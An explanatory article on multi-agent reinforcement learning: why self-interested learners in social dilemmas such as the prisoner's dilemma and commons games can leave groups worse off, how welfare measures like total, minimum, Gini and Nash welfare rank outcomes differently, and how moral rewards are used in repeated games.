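# Self-interested reward and social welfare in multi-agent reinforcement learning

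## Why agents that maximise their own reward can leave the group worse off

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent usually learns to maximise its own reward, and in this arrangement no agent is maximising the result for the group. Even when every agent has learned its own task well, the agents may collect less reward in total than they could have, the worst-off may receive less, or the gap between them may widen. Researchers have worked on this problem since the 1990s, starting with two-player games small enough to write out in a table.

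### From one learner to several

Take a single agent first. At each time step it observes a state (its position on a grid, say), chooses an action, receives a number as its reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy is its rule for choosing: for every state, a probability for each available action. The agent's aim is to make its return large. The return is the sum of the rewards it collects over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

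return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. The closer γ is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to later rewards.

Theorists call this setting a Markov decision process, provided that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action and not on anything earlier. A common way to learn in it is Q-learning. For each state s and action a, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking a in s and choosing well from then on. After every step it nudges the estimate towards what it has just seen:

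Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is the error, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of that error the agent corrects in each update. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to explore. According to *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023), the estimates converge on the true values if there are finitely many states and actions and α meets certain conditions.

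In a Markov game, several agents act in the same environment. Each agent has its own reward function, and both its reward and the next state depend on the joint action, which is the list of every agent's action. The agents are a team if their reward functions are identical, and pure rivals if their rewards always sum to zero. All other Markov games are mixed-motive games, in which the agents have some interests in common and some opposed. The problem of self-interested agents leaving the group worse off arises mostly in these games.

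In a Markov game, an agent's best policy depends on the policies the other agents follow. The simplest way to train agents is to ignore this dependence. An independent learner runs a single-agent method such as Q-learning on its own experience and reward, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, contrasted such learners with "joint action learners", which observe the other agents' actions and estimate a value for each combination of actions.

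*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the exact condition under which an agent can safely treat the other agents as part of the environment. If the others hold their policies fixed, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and its optimal policy is a best reply to them. If the others are learning too, their policies change, so the same action in the same state starts to produce different results, and the convergence proof for Q-learning no longer applies.

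### The prisoner's dilemma

A Markov game with only one state and one step is a table of payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the reward of the agent whose choices label the rows.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

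If the other agent cooperates, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 4. If the other agent defects, cooperating earns 1 and defecting earns 2. Defecting earns 1 more in either case, so the agent has no need to guess what the other will do. The other agent faces the same rewards, so both defect and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. It also has the lowest collective return in the table, where the collective return is the sum of both agents' returns. That sum is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 4 if both defect, because each switch to defection adds 1 to the return of the agent that switches and takes 2 from the other's.

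A learning agent can learn to defect without any of this reasoning. If its partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 1 + 2p on average and defecting earns 2 + 2p, so defecting earns 1 more for every p. Early in training, when the partner still chooses at random, defection is worth 3 and cooperation 2. As the partner also learns to defect, those values fall to 2 and 1. Each agent ranks its two actions correctly throughout, but its average reward falls from 2.5 when both choose at random to 2 when both have learned to defect.

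Two separate motives push towards defection. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use the conventional letters for the four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation (3 here), P for mutual defection (2), T for the temptation of defecting against a cooperator (4) and S for the "sucker" who cooperates with a defector (1). A game is a social dilemma on their definition if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if at least one of two further inequalities holds. The inequality T > R is greed: an agent gains by exploiting a cooperator. The inequality P > S is fear: an agent that expects defection does better to defect as well. (The condition 2R > T + S, here 6 > 5, rules out games in which the agents would do better by taking turns at exploiting each other.)

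The prisoner's dilemma gives agents both motives to defect, greed and fear, each worth 1 in the table above. Other games give them only one. Chicken has greed but no fear, because an agent facing a defector does better by cooperating. Agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect; if only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. The stag hunt has fear but no greed. Agents get 4 each if they hunt together and 1 each if both desert; if only one deserts, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Which remedies work depends on the motives. A credible assurance that the other agent will cooperate solves the stag hunt completely, but in the prisoner's dilemma an agent with that assurance still gets 4 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating.

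### The same problem with many agents

The linear public goods game carries the dilemma to any number of agents. There are n of them, and each can pay into a common pool. A unit paid in costs the giver 1 and returns k/n to each of the n agents, the giver included, so the group as a whole receives k. If agent i contributes cᵢ, its reward is

rᵢ = −cᵢ + (k/n)(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

If agent i contributes one more unit to the pool, its own reward changes by k/n − 1, which is negative when k is less than n. The group's total reward changes by k − 1, which is positive when k is more than 1. So when k is between 1 and n, contributing lowers the agent's own reward but raises the group's total. There is no dilemma outside that range, because a contribution lowers the group's total when k is below 1 and raises the contributor's own reward when k is above n.

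With four agents and k = 2, each agent's net payoff is 0 if nobody gives and 1 if all four give one unit. If only one agent withholds, it gets 1.5 and the other three get 0.5 each. Withholding gains an agent 0.5 whatever the others do, so greed and fear are again equal. If k stays the same, the incentive to withhold grows with the size of the group. In a group of 100, a giver recovers only 0.02 of each unit it gives.

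The prisoner's dilemma above is a small public goods game. If two agents each have a fixed income of 2 and can contribute either nothing or 3 units, and k is 4/3, their payoffs are exactly those in the table.

A higher total need not help everybody, which is easier to see with more agents. Suppose only one of the four gives. The total rises from 0 to 1, but the giver drops from 0 to −0.5 and becomes the poorest of the four. The outcome is therefore better when measured by the collective return but worse when measured by the minimum return, which is the return of the worst-off agent.

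### Conflicting incentives and missed opportunities

Agents can do poorly as a group even when their incentives don't conflict, simply because they fail to find a policy that would be better for every one of them. The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes "conflict", in which selfish incentives diverge from the collective good, from "miscoordination", in which agents with the same objective still fall short of it.

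Garrido-Merchán gives a clear example of the second kind. Two agents receive the same reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense, and each has three actions. If both choose the first action they get 10, if both choose the second they get 6, and if both choose the third they get 4. If one chooses the first and the other the second, they get −20, and any other mismatch gives 0. While a learner's partner is still exploring at random, the learner's first action averages (10 − 20 + 0)/3, or −3.33, its second −4.67 and its third 1.33. The third looks best to both agents, so they settle on it and get 4 when they could have got 10. Claus and Boutilier had earlier varied the mismatch penalty in experiments on a similar game, and found that the larger the penalty, the less often the learners reached one of the best outcomes.

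A practical test for telling the two cases apart is whether any agent would gain by unilaterally leaving the better outcome. No agent would gain by leaving the outcome where each receives 10, but either agent would gain by defecting from mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Under the survey's definitions, a failed stag hunt counts as conflict because the two hunters' rewards are not identical. But neither hunter gains by deserting once both are hunting, so for choosing a remedy it belongs with the coordination failures.

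*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment with two GPT-3.5 models, one fine-tuned on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. Because both models had the goal of letting the ambulance pass, a shared convention or brief communication would be enough to fix the problem. The survey expects such failures to become rarer as systems become more capable. It does not expect the same for conflict, where more capable agents may produce worse outcomes because they are better at pursuing the incentives that cause the harm.

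### Early experiments

Cooperation can be an equilibrium if the prisoner's dilemma is repeated indefinitely. Suppose one agent plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's last move. Always cooperating against it earns 3 per round, a return of 3/(1 − γ). Always defecting earns 4 once and 2 in every later round, a return of 4 + 2γ/(1 − γ). When γ is above ½, cooperating earns more than defecting, and alternating between the two moves does no better than cooperating. A pair of tit-for-tat policies is therefore an equilibrium for patient agents, and each agent earns 3 per round. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, but two patient learners that end up there each earn 2 per round when both could earn 3.

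Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested Q-learners in the repeated game. All of the learners found optimal play against tit-for-tat, which never changes. They had difficulty against a second Q-learner, partly because the opponent's adaptation kept changing the environment and partly because neither had a built-in policy for encouraging cooperation. Learners that remembered more past rounds, stored their estimates in lookup tables and explored for longer did best. Later work suggests that the outcome depends on details a best-reply analysis leaves out. Vassiliades and Christodoulou (2010), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran an evolutionary search over payoff values and quickly found valid payoff structures that encouraged learners to cooperate. Dolgopolov, in *Reinforcement Learning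 in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, proves for a wide class of Q-learning methods that the learners always end in one of two states, and that the learning rate and the payoffs together determine whether they cooperate or defect. Self-interested training therefore makes mutual defection likely in this game, but not certain.

Leibo and colleagues objected to modelling cooperation as a single choice in a payoff table. In real life, cooperation is a property of a whole course of behaviour, which an agent has to learn to carry out. They therefore defined a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game with cooperative and defecting policies whose long-run returns satisfy the same inequalities as the table's payoffs R, P, S and T. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples, which are worth 1 each and grow back after a delay. Either agent can fire a beam, which earns nothing directly, but two hits remove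 the rival from the game for a while. After 40 million training steps, independent learners fired often where apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, and much less where apples were plentiful or removal was brief.

To find out what kind of dilemma this was, Leibo and colleagues took peaceful policies from the plentiful settings and aggressive ones from the scarce settings, played them against each other and put the average returns in a two-by-two table. When the result was a social dilemma, it was mostly a prisoner's dilemma. Agents had a reason to attack out of greed, to have all the apples to themselves, and out of fear of being the one shot at. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, but a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never had any.

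Their second game, Wolfpack, rewards two wolves more for catching prey together than alone, and it too can reduce to a prisoner's dilemma. Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. The proposed explanation is that extra capacity favours the behaviour that is harder to learn, which is aiming at a moving rival rather than picking apples in Gathering, and hunting together rather than alone in Wolfpack. A high γ favours cooperation against tit-for-tat, but in both of these games agents that discounted the future less defected more readily. In Gathering, this is probably because removing a rival increases an agent's reward only later.

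### What trains the agent and what judges the group

In Gathering, the researchers counted beam shots as a measure of aggression, but the count was never part of any agent's reward. The same is true of measures of how well a group is doing. An observer calculates the total, the minimum or some measure of inequality across the agents, and the result affects training only if somebody includes it in what the agents learn from, as designers do when they add a moral reward to the game's own.

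The observer's figure also depends on choices that the agents' rewards do not determine. If we multiply every reward of the second agent in the prisoner's dilemma by ten, its best replies and the equilibrium stay the same. But the total is now 33 for mutual cooperation and 41 if the second agent alone defects, so someone who judges by the sum would now prefer that the first agent be exploited. Adding up returns makes sense only if a unit of reward means the same for each agent. The sum also does not measure anyone's happiness. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses "welfare" for an aggregate of how far the agents achieve their objectives, and states that it does not mean wellbeing.

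Any such measure also covers only the agents whose returns go into it. Suppose the two players in the table are shops, and cooperating means keeping prices high. Each shop earns 3, instead of the 2 it would earn if they competed. The total and the minimum are both higher and the two shares are equal, but these measures leave out the customers, who pay the higher prices.

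## How a group's returns are summarised: total, minimum, Gini and Nash measures

An observer who wants to judge a group starts with a list of returns, one per agent, and usually boils it down to a single number. Economists call a formula that does this a social welfare function. Researchers in multi-agent learning have borrowed several, and the choice matters because the formulas rank quite ordinary outcomes differently. Take three groups of five agents:

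- Lopsided, with returns (300, 300, 300, 300, 0)
- Level, with returns (200, 200, 200, 200, 200)
- Poor, with returns (10, 10, 10, 10, 10)

In the formulas below, R₁ to R_N are the returns of the N agents. These returns include only game reward, not any moral reward a designer has added for training.

### Total and minimum

The collective return, R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N, is 1,200 for Lopsided, 1,000 for Level and 50 for Poor. Giving any agent one more unit of reward raises the total by one, and moving reward between agents leaves it unchanged. Lopsided therefore comes first, although one of its agents has nothing. In the game Clean Up, discussed later, one agent likewise received nothing although the total was high. Dividing by N gives the average, which ranks groups of the same size in the same order. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) points out that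 even an unweighted average is a judgement about how value should be distributed.

By minimum return, min(R₁, …, R_N), Level ranks first with 200, Poor second with 10 and Lopsided last with 0. The minimum depends only on the worst-off agent's return, so it would still be 200 if four of Level's agents rose to 1,000 each. Any gain for the worst-off agent, however small, also outweighs any loss to the others. Poor ranks above Lopsided because one agent has 10 more, although the other four have 290 less each. Leximin, a refinement, breaks ties by comparing the second-lowest returns, then the third-lowest, and so on, but it still gives absolute priority to the poorest agent.

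### The Gini coefficient and the equality score

The Gini coefficient adds up the gaps between all pairs of agents and compares them with the total:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N × collective return)

equality score = 1 − G

In Lopsided, four pairs of agents differ by 300. The double sum counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 2,400. The denominator is 2 × 5 × 1,200, or 12,000, so G is 0.2 and the equality score is 0.8. Level and Poor have no gaps, so both have an equality score of 1.

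Multiplying every return by the same number leaves the score unchanged, so Level and Poor get the same score. The score can also rise when agents lose reward. A group with returns (300, 300, 300, 300, 10) scores 0.81, and cutting the four higher returns to 10 raises the score to 1 without helping anyone.

Small groups bring another complication. If one agent has everything, G equals (N − 1)/N, which is 0.5 for two agents and 0.8 for five. The equality score of a pair can therefore never fall below 0.5, however badly one of them does. Multiplying G by N/(N − 1) corrects this, so that complete inequality scores 0 in a group of any size. For two agents with returns a and b, the corrected score simplifies to

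two-agent equality = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

*Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) uses the corrected equality score. For prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 4 and 1, this score is 0.4, while the uncorrected score is 0.7. Equality scores from different papers are therefore directly comparable only if the papers use the same version.

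Multiplying the equality score by the total removes most of the incentive to level down. The product is 960 for Lopsided, 1,000 for Level and 50 for Poor. With the correction for group size, Lopsided drops to 900 and the order stays the same. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) used equality times productivity as one of two training targets for a simulated government that sets taxes. For two agents with returns a and b, the product with the corrected score is (a + b) − |a − b|, which is twice the smaller return. Maximising it is therefore the same as maximising the minimum return (maximin), even if the designer chose it as a compromise between equality and output.

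### Nash welfare, generalised Gini welfare and alpha-fairness

Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns:

Nash welfare = (R₁ × R₂ × … × R_N)^(1/N)

Some authors leave out the root, which doesn't affect the ranking. Doubling any one agent's return doubles the product, so 10 more for an agent that has 10 counts as much as 200 more for an agent that has 200. Level scores 200, Poor 10 and Lopsided 0.

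Nash welfare, unlike the total, ranks outcomes the same way whatever units each agent's payoffs are measured in. Multiplying the second agent's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by ten made the total highest when the first agent was exploited. Nash welfare is still higher under mutual cooperation, at about 9.5 against 6.3, because the multiplication scales the Nash welfare of every outcome by the same factor. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a learner that collected gold, gems and swords, treating each resource as a separate user with its own reward. A learner trained on a weighted sum tended to neglect swords. When the researchers raised the reward for swords to 50, it collected swords and neglected gems instead. A learner trained on Nash welfare collected roughly the same mix both times.

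Nash welfare is zero if any agent's return is zero, so Lopsided ties with a group in which nobody has anything. Fan and colleagues therefore maximised the sum of ln(Rᵢ + λ), where λ is a small positive constant. Adding λ can change the ranking. Without λ, Nash welfare places Poor above Lopsided. With λ = 1, Lopsided scores 22.8 and Poor 12.0, and Lopsided stays ahead unless λ is smaller than about 0.00001.

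Generalised Gini welfare sorts the returns from lowest to highest and gives larger weights to the lower ones:

generalised Gini welfare = w₁R₍₁₎ + w₂R₍₂₎ + … + w_N R₍N₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > w_N > 0

Here R₍₁₎ is the lowest return and the weights sum to 1. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) note in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* that the measure approaches the average as the weights approach equality, and the minimum as w₁ approaches 1. In the example, Lopsided scores 300 × (1 − w₁) and Level scores 200, so Lopsided scores higher only if w₁, the poorest agent's weight, is below one third. If each weight is half the one before, w₁ is 16/31 and Lopsided scores 145.

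Equality times total belongs to this family. For five agents, it equals five times a generalised Gini welfare with weights 9/25, 7/25, 5/25, 3/25 and 1/25, from the poorest agent to the richest. The correction for group size changes the weights to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The richest agent then has no weight, so a further gain to it does not change the product.

Alpha-fairness puts the total, Nash welfare and the minimum on one scale, controlled by a number α ≥ 0:

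W_α = Σᵢ Rᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α), or Σᵢ ln Rᵢ when α = 1

At α = 0, this is the total. At α = 1, it ranks outcomes as Nash welfare does, and as α grows, it approaches the minimum. Fan and colleagues use an equivalent family called p-means, with p = 1 − α. In the example, Lopsided scores higher than Level until α reaches about 0.45, after which Level scores higher. Zheng and colleagues apply the same curve to each simulated worker's money, so that an extra coin is worth less to a rich worker than to a poor one.

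| Measure | Lopsided | Level | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective return | 1,200 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Minimum return | 0 | 200 | 10 |
| Equality score | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Equality × total | 960 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Nash welfare | 0 | 200 | 10 |
| Generalised Gini welfare (each weight half the last) | 145 | 200 | 10 |
| Alpha-fairness, α = ½ | 139 | 141 | 32 |

Some theorists try to settle the choice by listing the properties a fair measure should have. Siddique and colleagues require three. Efficiency means that making one agent better off and nobody worse off counts as an improvement. Impartiality means that swapping the agents' names makes no difference. Equity, or the Pigou-Dalton principle, means that a transfer from a richer agent to a poorer one counts as an improvement if it is too small to reverse their positions. The total fails equity, the equality score fails efficiency, and generalised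 Gini welfare satisfies all three. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2022) starts from four axioms and proves that only Nash welfare satisfies them all, which rules out minimum and generalised Gini welfare. The two results are compatible because they start from different requirements, and a designer still has to decide which requirements to accept.

### The four measures from the commons game

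Many multi-agent experiments take their measures from Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. They trained independent learners to collect apples on a shared map. Apples grow back faster where more uncollected apples are nearby, and never grow back in an area that the agents have stripped bare. As in Gathering, agents can fire a beam at each other, and here a hit removes an agent for 25 steps. Because no single number described such a group adequately, Perolat and colleagues tracked four:

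- Efficiency is the collective return divided by the number of steps in the episode.
- Equality is one minus the uncorrected Gini coefficient of the agents' returns.
- Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect rewards.
- Peace is the average number of agents that are not in time-out at a given step.

In an episode of 1,000 steps, efficiency would be 1.2 for Lopsided, 1.0 for Level and 0.05 for Poor. We cannot work out their sustainability or peace, because those depend on when the rewards arrived and who shot whom. If agents collect at a steady rate through all 1,000 steps, sustainability is about 500. If they strip the map evenly over the first 200 steps and get nothing afterwards, it is about 100. Sustainability does not measure how much agents collect, so an agent that finds a single apple at step 900 scores 900.

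The four measures moved in different directions during training, so an observer who tracked only peace would have misread both the collapse in harvests and the recovery. For roughly the first 900 episodes the agents wandered about, apples stayed plentiful and efficiency was near its peak. Peace rose as the agents learned not to use the beam. Then they became good at harvesting and began to strip the map. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random. From about episode 1,500 they learned to shoot each other over the scarce apples. Peace fell, but efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their starting levels because time-outs left fewer agents harvesting at once.

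In one experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire the beam, and it learned to guard a territory, harvest it sustainably and earn more than the others. When all the agents were armed, inequality was higher on maps whose layout let them keep each other out.

### Ranking the outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma

The measures also rank the four cells of the prisoner's dilemma differently. The two cells in which only one agent defects mirror each other, so they share a column in the table. Equality is calculated with the two-agent version of its formula.

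| Measure | Both cooperate (3, 3) | One defects (4, 1) | Both defect (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective return | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Minimum return | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Equality score | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Equality × total | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Nash welfare | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Mutual cooperation ranks first in every row, but it ties with mutual defection when outcomes are judged only by equality. A moral reward based on equality would therefore give two agents no reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

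The measures differ mainly in how they rank exploitation against mutual defection. Exploitation has the higher total, 5 against 4, but the lower minimum, 1 against 2, and the two outcomes have equal Nash welfare. Alpha-fairness ranks exploitation higher for any α below 1 and mutual defection higher for any α above 1. This matters for training because an agent whose partner defects has to choose between these two outcomes. It does best to go on cooperating and be exploited if it is rewarded with the total, but to defect in return if it is rewarded with the minimum.

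### Measuring each step or the whole run

Suppose two agents in the repeated game take turns exploiting each other, so that the payoffs alternate between (4, 1) and (1, 4). Each agent earns 5 every two rounds, so their returns over the whole run are equal. Each averages 2.5 per round, more than the 2 from mutual defection.

Tennant and colleagues calculate the minimum and the equality score in each round, then sum each measure over 10,000 rounds. By this method, turn-taking scores 1 per round on the minimum and 0.4 on equality, while mutual defection scores 2 on the minimum and 1 on equality.

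| Over 10,000 rounds | Taking turns | Both always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Collective return | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum, added up round by round | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Minimum of the final returns | 25,000 | 20,000 |

The total is the same whether we add up by agent or by round first, but the minimum depends on the order of calculation, and that order determines which behaviour looks better. A designer who uses the per-round minimum as a reward will train agents not to take turns, even in games where taking turns is the best arrangement available.

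Measuring only at the end can be wrong too. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) compare two ways of delivering 80,000 vaccine doses over four months. In one plan, country A gets 20,000 in each of the first two months and country B gets 20,000 in each of the last two. In the other, both get 10,000 every month. Each country ends with 40,000 under both plans, but halfway through the first, A has all its doses and B has none, and people in B may fall ill while they wait. Alamdari and colleagues therefore distinguish long-term fairness, judged once at the end, from periodic fairness, judged at regular intervals on what each party has received so far. Final returns are probably the right measure if agents can save what they earn, but they are the wrong one if an agent can starve in the meantime.

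Judging a run by its end also makes training harder, because the learner hears nothing until then. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by paying their simulated government, at each step, the change in welfare since the step before:

reward at step t = W_t − W_(t−1)

Without discounting, these payments add up to the final welfare minus the starting welfare, so the learner gets frequent feedback on a measure of the whole run. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) addresses a related difficulty. Its agents compare their own rewards with those of others, but two agents that do equally well rarely pick an apple at the same moment. Each agent therefore has a running score that fades over time and adds each new reward, and the agents compare those scores.

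### Negative returns and the choice of zero

The equality score assumes that returns are positive. With returns of 4 and −2, the two-agent version gives 1 − 6/2, or −2. With 1 and −1, the denominator is zero, so the score is undefined. With −1 and −3, the denominator is negative and the score is 1.5, which is higher than the score of 1 for perfect equality. Two agents that each lose 10 also score 1. In one experiment with coding agents, discussed later, equality was perfect while output was negative.

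Nash welfare fails differently. The product of −2 and −3 is 6, the same as the product of 2 and 3. Fan and colleagues restrict their method to policies that give every user a non-negative return. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) instead splits gains from losses, applies the same kind of weighted power mean to each, and subtracts the losses:

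u = (Σⱼ wⱼ max(Rⱼ, 0)^ρ)^(1/ρ) − (Σⱼ wⱼ max(−Rⱼ, 0)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

This formula is defined for any mix of positive and negative returns when ρ is positive, but a ρ below 1 makes the first term favour equal gains and the second favour unequal losses. With ρ = ½ and equal weights, two losses of 5 reduce u by 5, while a loss of 10 for one agent and none for the other reduces it by only 2.5.

Adding a constant to make every return positive does not fix the Gini and Nash measures, because their results depend on the constant even though the agents' incentives stay the same. If we add 100 to each payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, the equality of the exploitative outcome rises from 0.4 to 0.99. Exploitation and mutual defection have equal Nash welfare under the original payoffs, but exploitation has more if we add 1 to each payoff, and mutual defection has more if we subtract 1. These measures have a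 clear interpretation only when a return of zero has a real meaning, such as an agent having no food. Adding a constant does not change how the total and the minimum rank outcomes, because it shifts all outcomes equally.

### Averaging before or after

Policies and environments usually involve chance, so an observer has to summarise many possible runs as well as many agents. The observer can either apply the measure to each run and average the results, which gives expected welfare, or average each agent's return over the runs and apply the measure to those averages, which gives the welfare of expected returns.

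Suppose a policy picks one of five agents at random in each run, gives it nothing and gives each of the others 300. Every run has the same distribution as Lopsided, so the minimum and Nash welfare are 0 in every run and 0 on average. But each agent has a four-in-five chance of 300, so its expected return is 240. The minimum and Nash welfare of these expected returns are both 240, and equality is perfect. A policy that always produces Level scores 200 either way, which is higher than this lottery's expected welfare but lower than the welfare of its expected returns. The total is the same whether returns are averaged over runs before or after they are added up. For Nash welfare and the other concave measures, expected welfare is never higher than the welfare of expected returns, by Jensen's inequality.

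Fan and colleagues choose expected welfare because the welfare of expected returns can rate a policy as fair even when it is unfair in every run. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue instead that only the welfare of expected returns properly guarantees fair treatment. Expected welfare cannot distinguish the lottery from a policy that always gives the same agent nothing, since both score 0 on the minimum and on Nash welfare in every run. If the same agents will play many runs and can carry their earnings over, the lottery is much fairer, and the welfare of expected returns reflects this. If each agent plays only one run, a fair chance beforehand is little help to the agent left with nothing, which favours expected welfare.

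In *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026) study a central platform that allocates resources among participants. They average each participant's return over runs before applying a welfare measure. If the participants are interchangeable and the policy ignores their identities, they all have the same expected return. Measures such as the minimum and generalised Gini welfare then equal the plain average, so a planner can find the fair optimum by maximising that average. This makes large problems manageable, but it doesn't limit how much participants' returns can differ in a single run.

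Expected welfare is also much harder to optimise than the welfare of expected returns. Fan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best expected Nash welfare in general, even in deterministic environments. An efficient algorithm can compute the best Nash welfare of expected returns when the states and actions fit in a table.

### Why a fair policy may need memory

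An ordinary reinforcement learner does not need memory, because the current state contains everything relevant to future reward. It may need memory when the objective is a nonlinear measure of the group's returns. If two agents want the last apple and the aim is to raise the minimum return, the right choice depends on which agent has less so far, and the state may not include that.

Fan and colleagues give an example with n agents, one of which is chosen at random to receive a reward of 1. The policy then chooses one agent to leave out, and all the others receive 1. A policy with memory leaves out the agent that was already rewarded, so every agent ends with 1 and Nash welfare is 1. A policy without memory picks the right agent only one time in n. Otherwise, one agent ends with 0 and Nash welfare is 0, so the expected Nash welfare is 1/n, or 0.2 with five agents.

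In the same example, the policy needs no memory if we average each agent's returns before computing the Nash welfare. A memoryless policy that leaves out an agent at random gives each agent an expected return of 1/n + (n − 1)/n = 1, which maximises the Nash welfare of the expected returns. Siddique and colleagues proved in 2020 that, in general, the welfare of expected returns can always be maximised by a policy that depends only on the current state, provided that it may randomise. The claim in the 2026 paper on inference-time alignment that the welfare-optimal action depends on the rewards so far is hard to reconcile with this proof, because that paper also optimises the welfare of expected returns. The claim does hold when the objective is expected welfare.

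Where memory is necessary, the usual remedy is to add each agent's running total to the state. Alamdari and colleagues show that standard methods such as Q-learning then apply to a wide class of fairness measures. The drawback is that the totals keep growing. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose a memory that fades:

Z_t = γₚ Z_(t−1) + u_t

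Here u_t is what an agent receives at step t, and γₚ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the past total carries over to the next step. If an agent can receive at most 1 per step, a full total can reach 1,000 after 1,000 steps, but a fading total with γₚ = 0.9 never exceeds 10. In the experiments, a learner with fading memory found fair policies, while a learner with full memory failed as the runs grew longer.

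Forgetting past rewards changes what counts as fair as well as what is feasible to learn. Kumar and Yeoh describe Alice, who collects rewards alone for ten steps before Bob arrives. A planner that remembers all past rewards and maximises the minimum return then gives everything to Bob until he catches up, even though Alice's earlier rewards deprived nobody. If the planner's memory fades, Alice starts to receive rewards again sooner. But if Alice had spent those ten steps taking rewards that should have been Bob's, the same fading would let her keep part of what she took.

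## Moral rewards in repeated two-player games

A designer who has chosen a measure of group welfare can also use it in training, as a moral reward that an agent earns for its effect on the group. In 2023, Tennant and colleagues compared five moral rewards in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as above. Their moral agents trained on the moral reward alone, so an agent's own payoff affected its learning only if the moral reward included it.

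All the agents were simple Q-learners. Each observed both moves from the previous round, which gives four possible states, and kept a table of eight value estimates, one for each combination of state and action. A run lasted 10,000 rounds, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.01. The agents began by moving at random, and the share of random moves fell steadily to zero by the last round. Tennant and colleagues ran every pairing of six agent types, one selfish and five moral, 100 times, in three games.

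### Five moral rewards

In these formulas, "own" is the agent's game reward in the current round and "other" is its partner's.

- Utilitarian: own + other
- Deontological: −5 if the agent defects after its partner cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0
- Equality: 1 − |own − other| / (own + other)
- Kindness: 5 if the agent cooperates, otherwise 0
- Mixed: β × (equality reward) + (1 − β) × (1 if the agent cooperates, otherwise 0), with β = 0.5 in the main experiments

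The rewards' names come from moral philosophy. Utilitarians judge an act by the total welfare it produces, deontologists by whether it breaks a rule, and virtue ethicists by the character it expresses, here fairness or kindness. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that the formulas are very simplified versions of these theories. For learning, the inputs to each reward matter more than the theory behind it. The utilitarian and equality rewards depend on payoffs, and therefore on the partner's move in the same round, while the kindness reward depends only on the agent's own move.

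The next table gives the reward for one round of the prisoner's dilemma. It leaves out the deontological agent, whose reward depends on the previous round.

| Agent | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates, partner defects | Agent defects, partner cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
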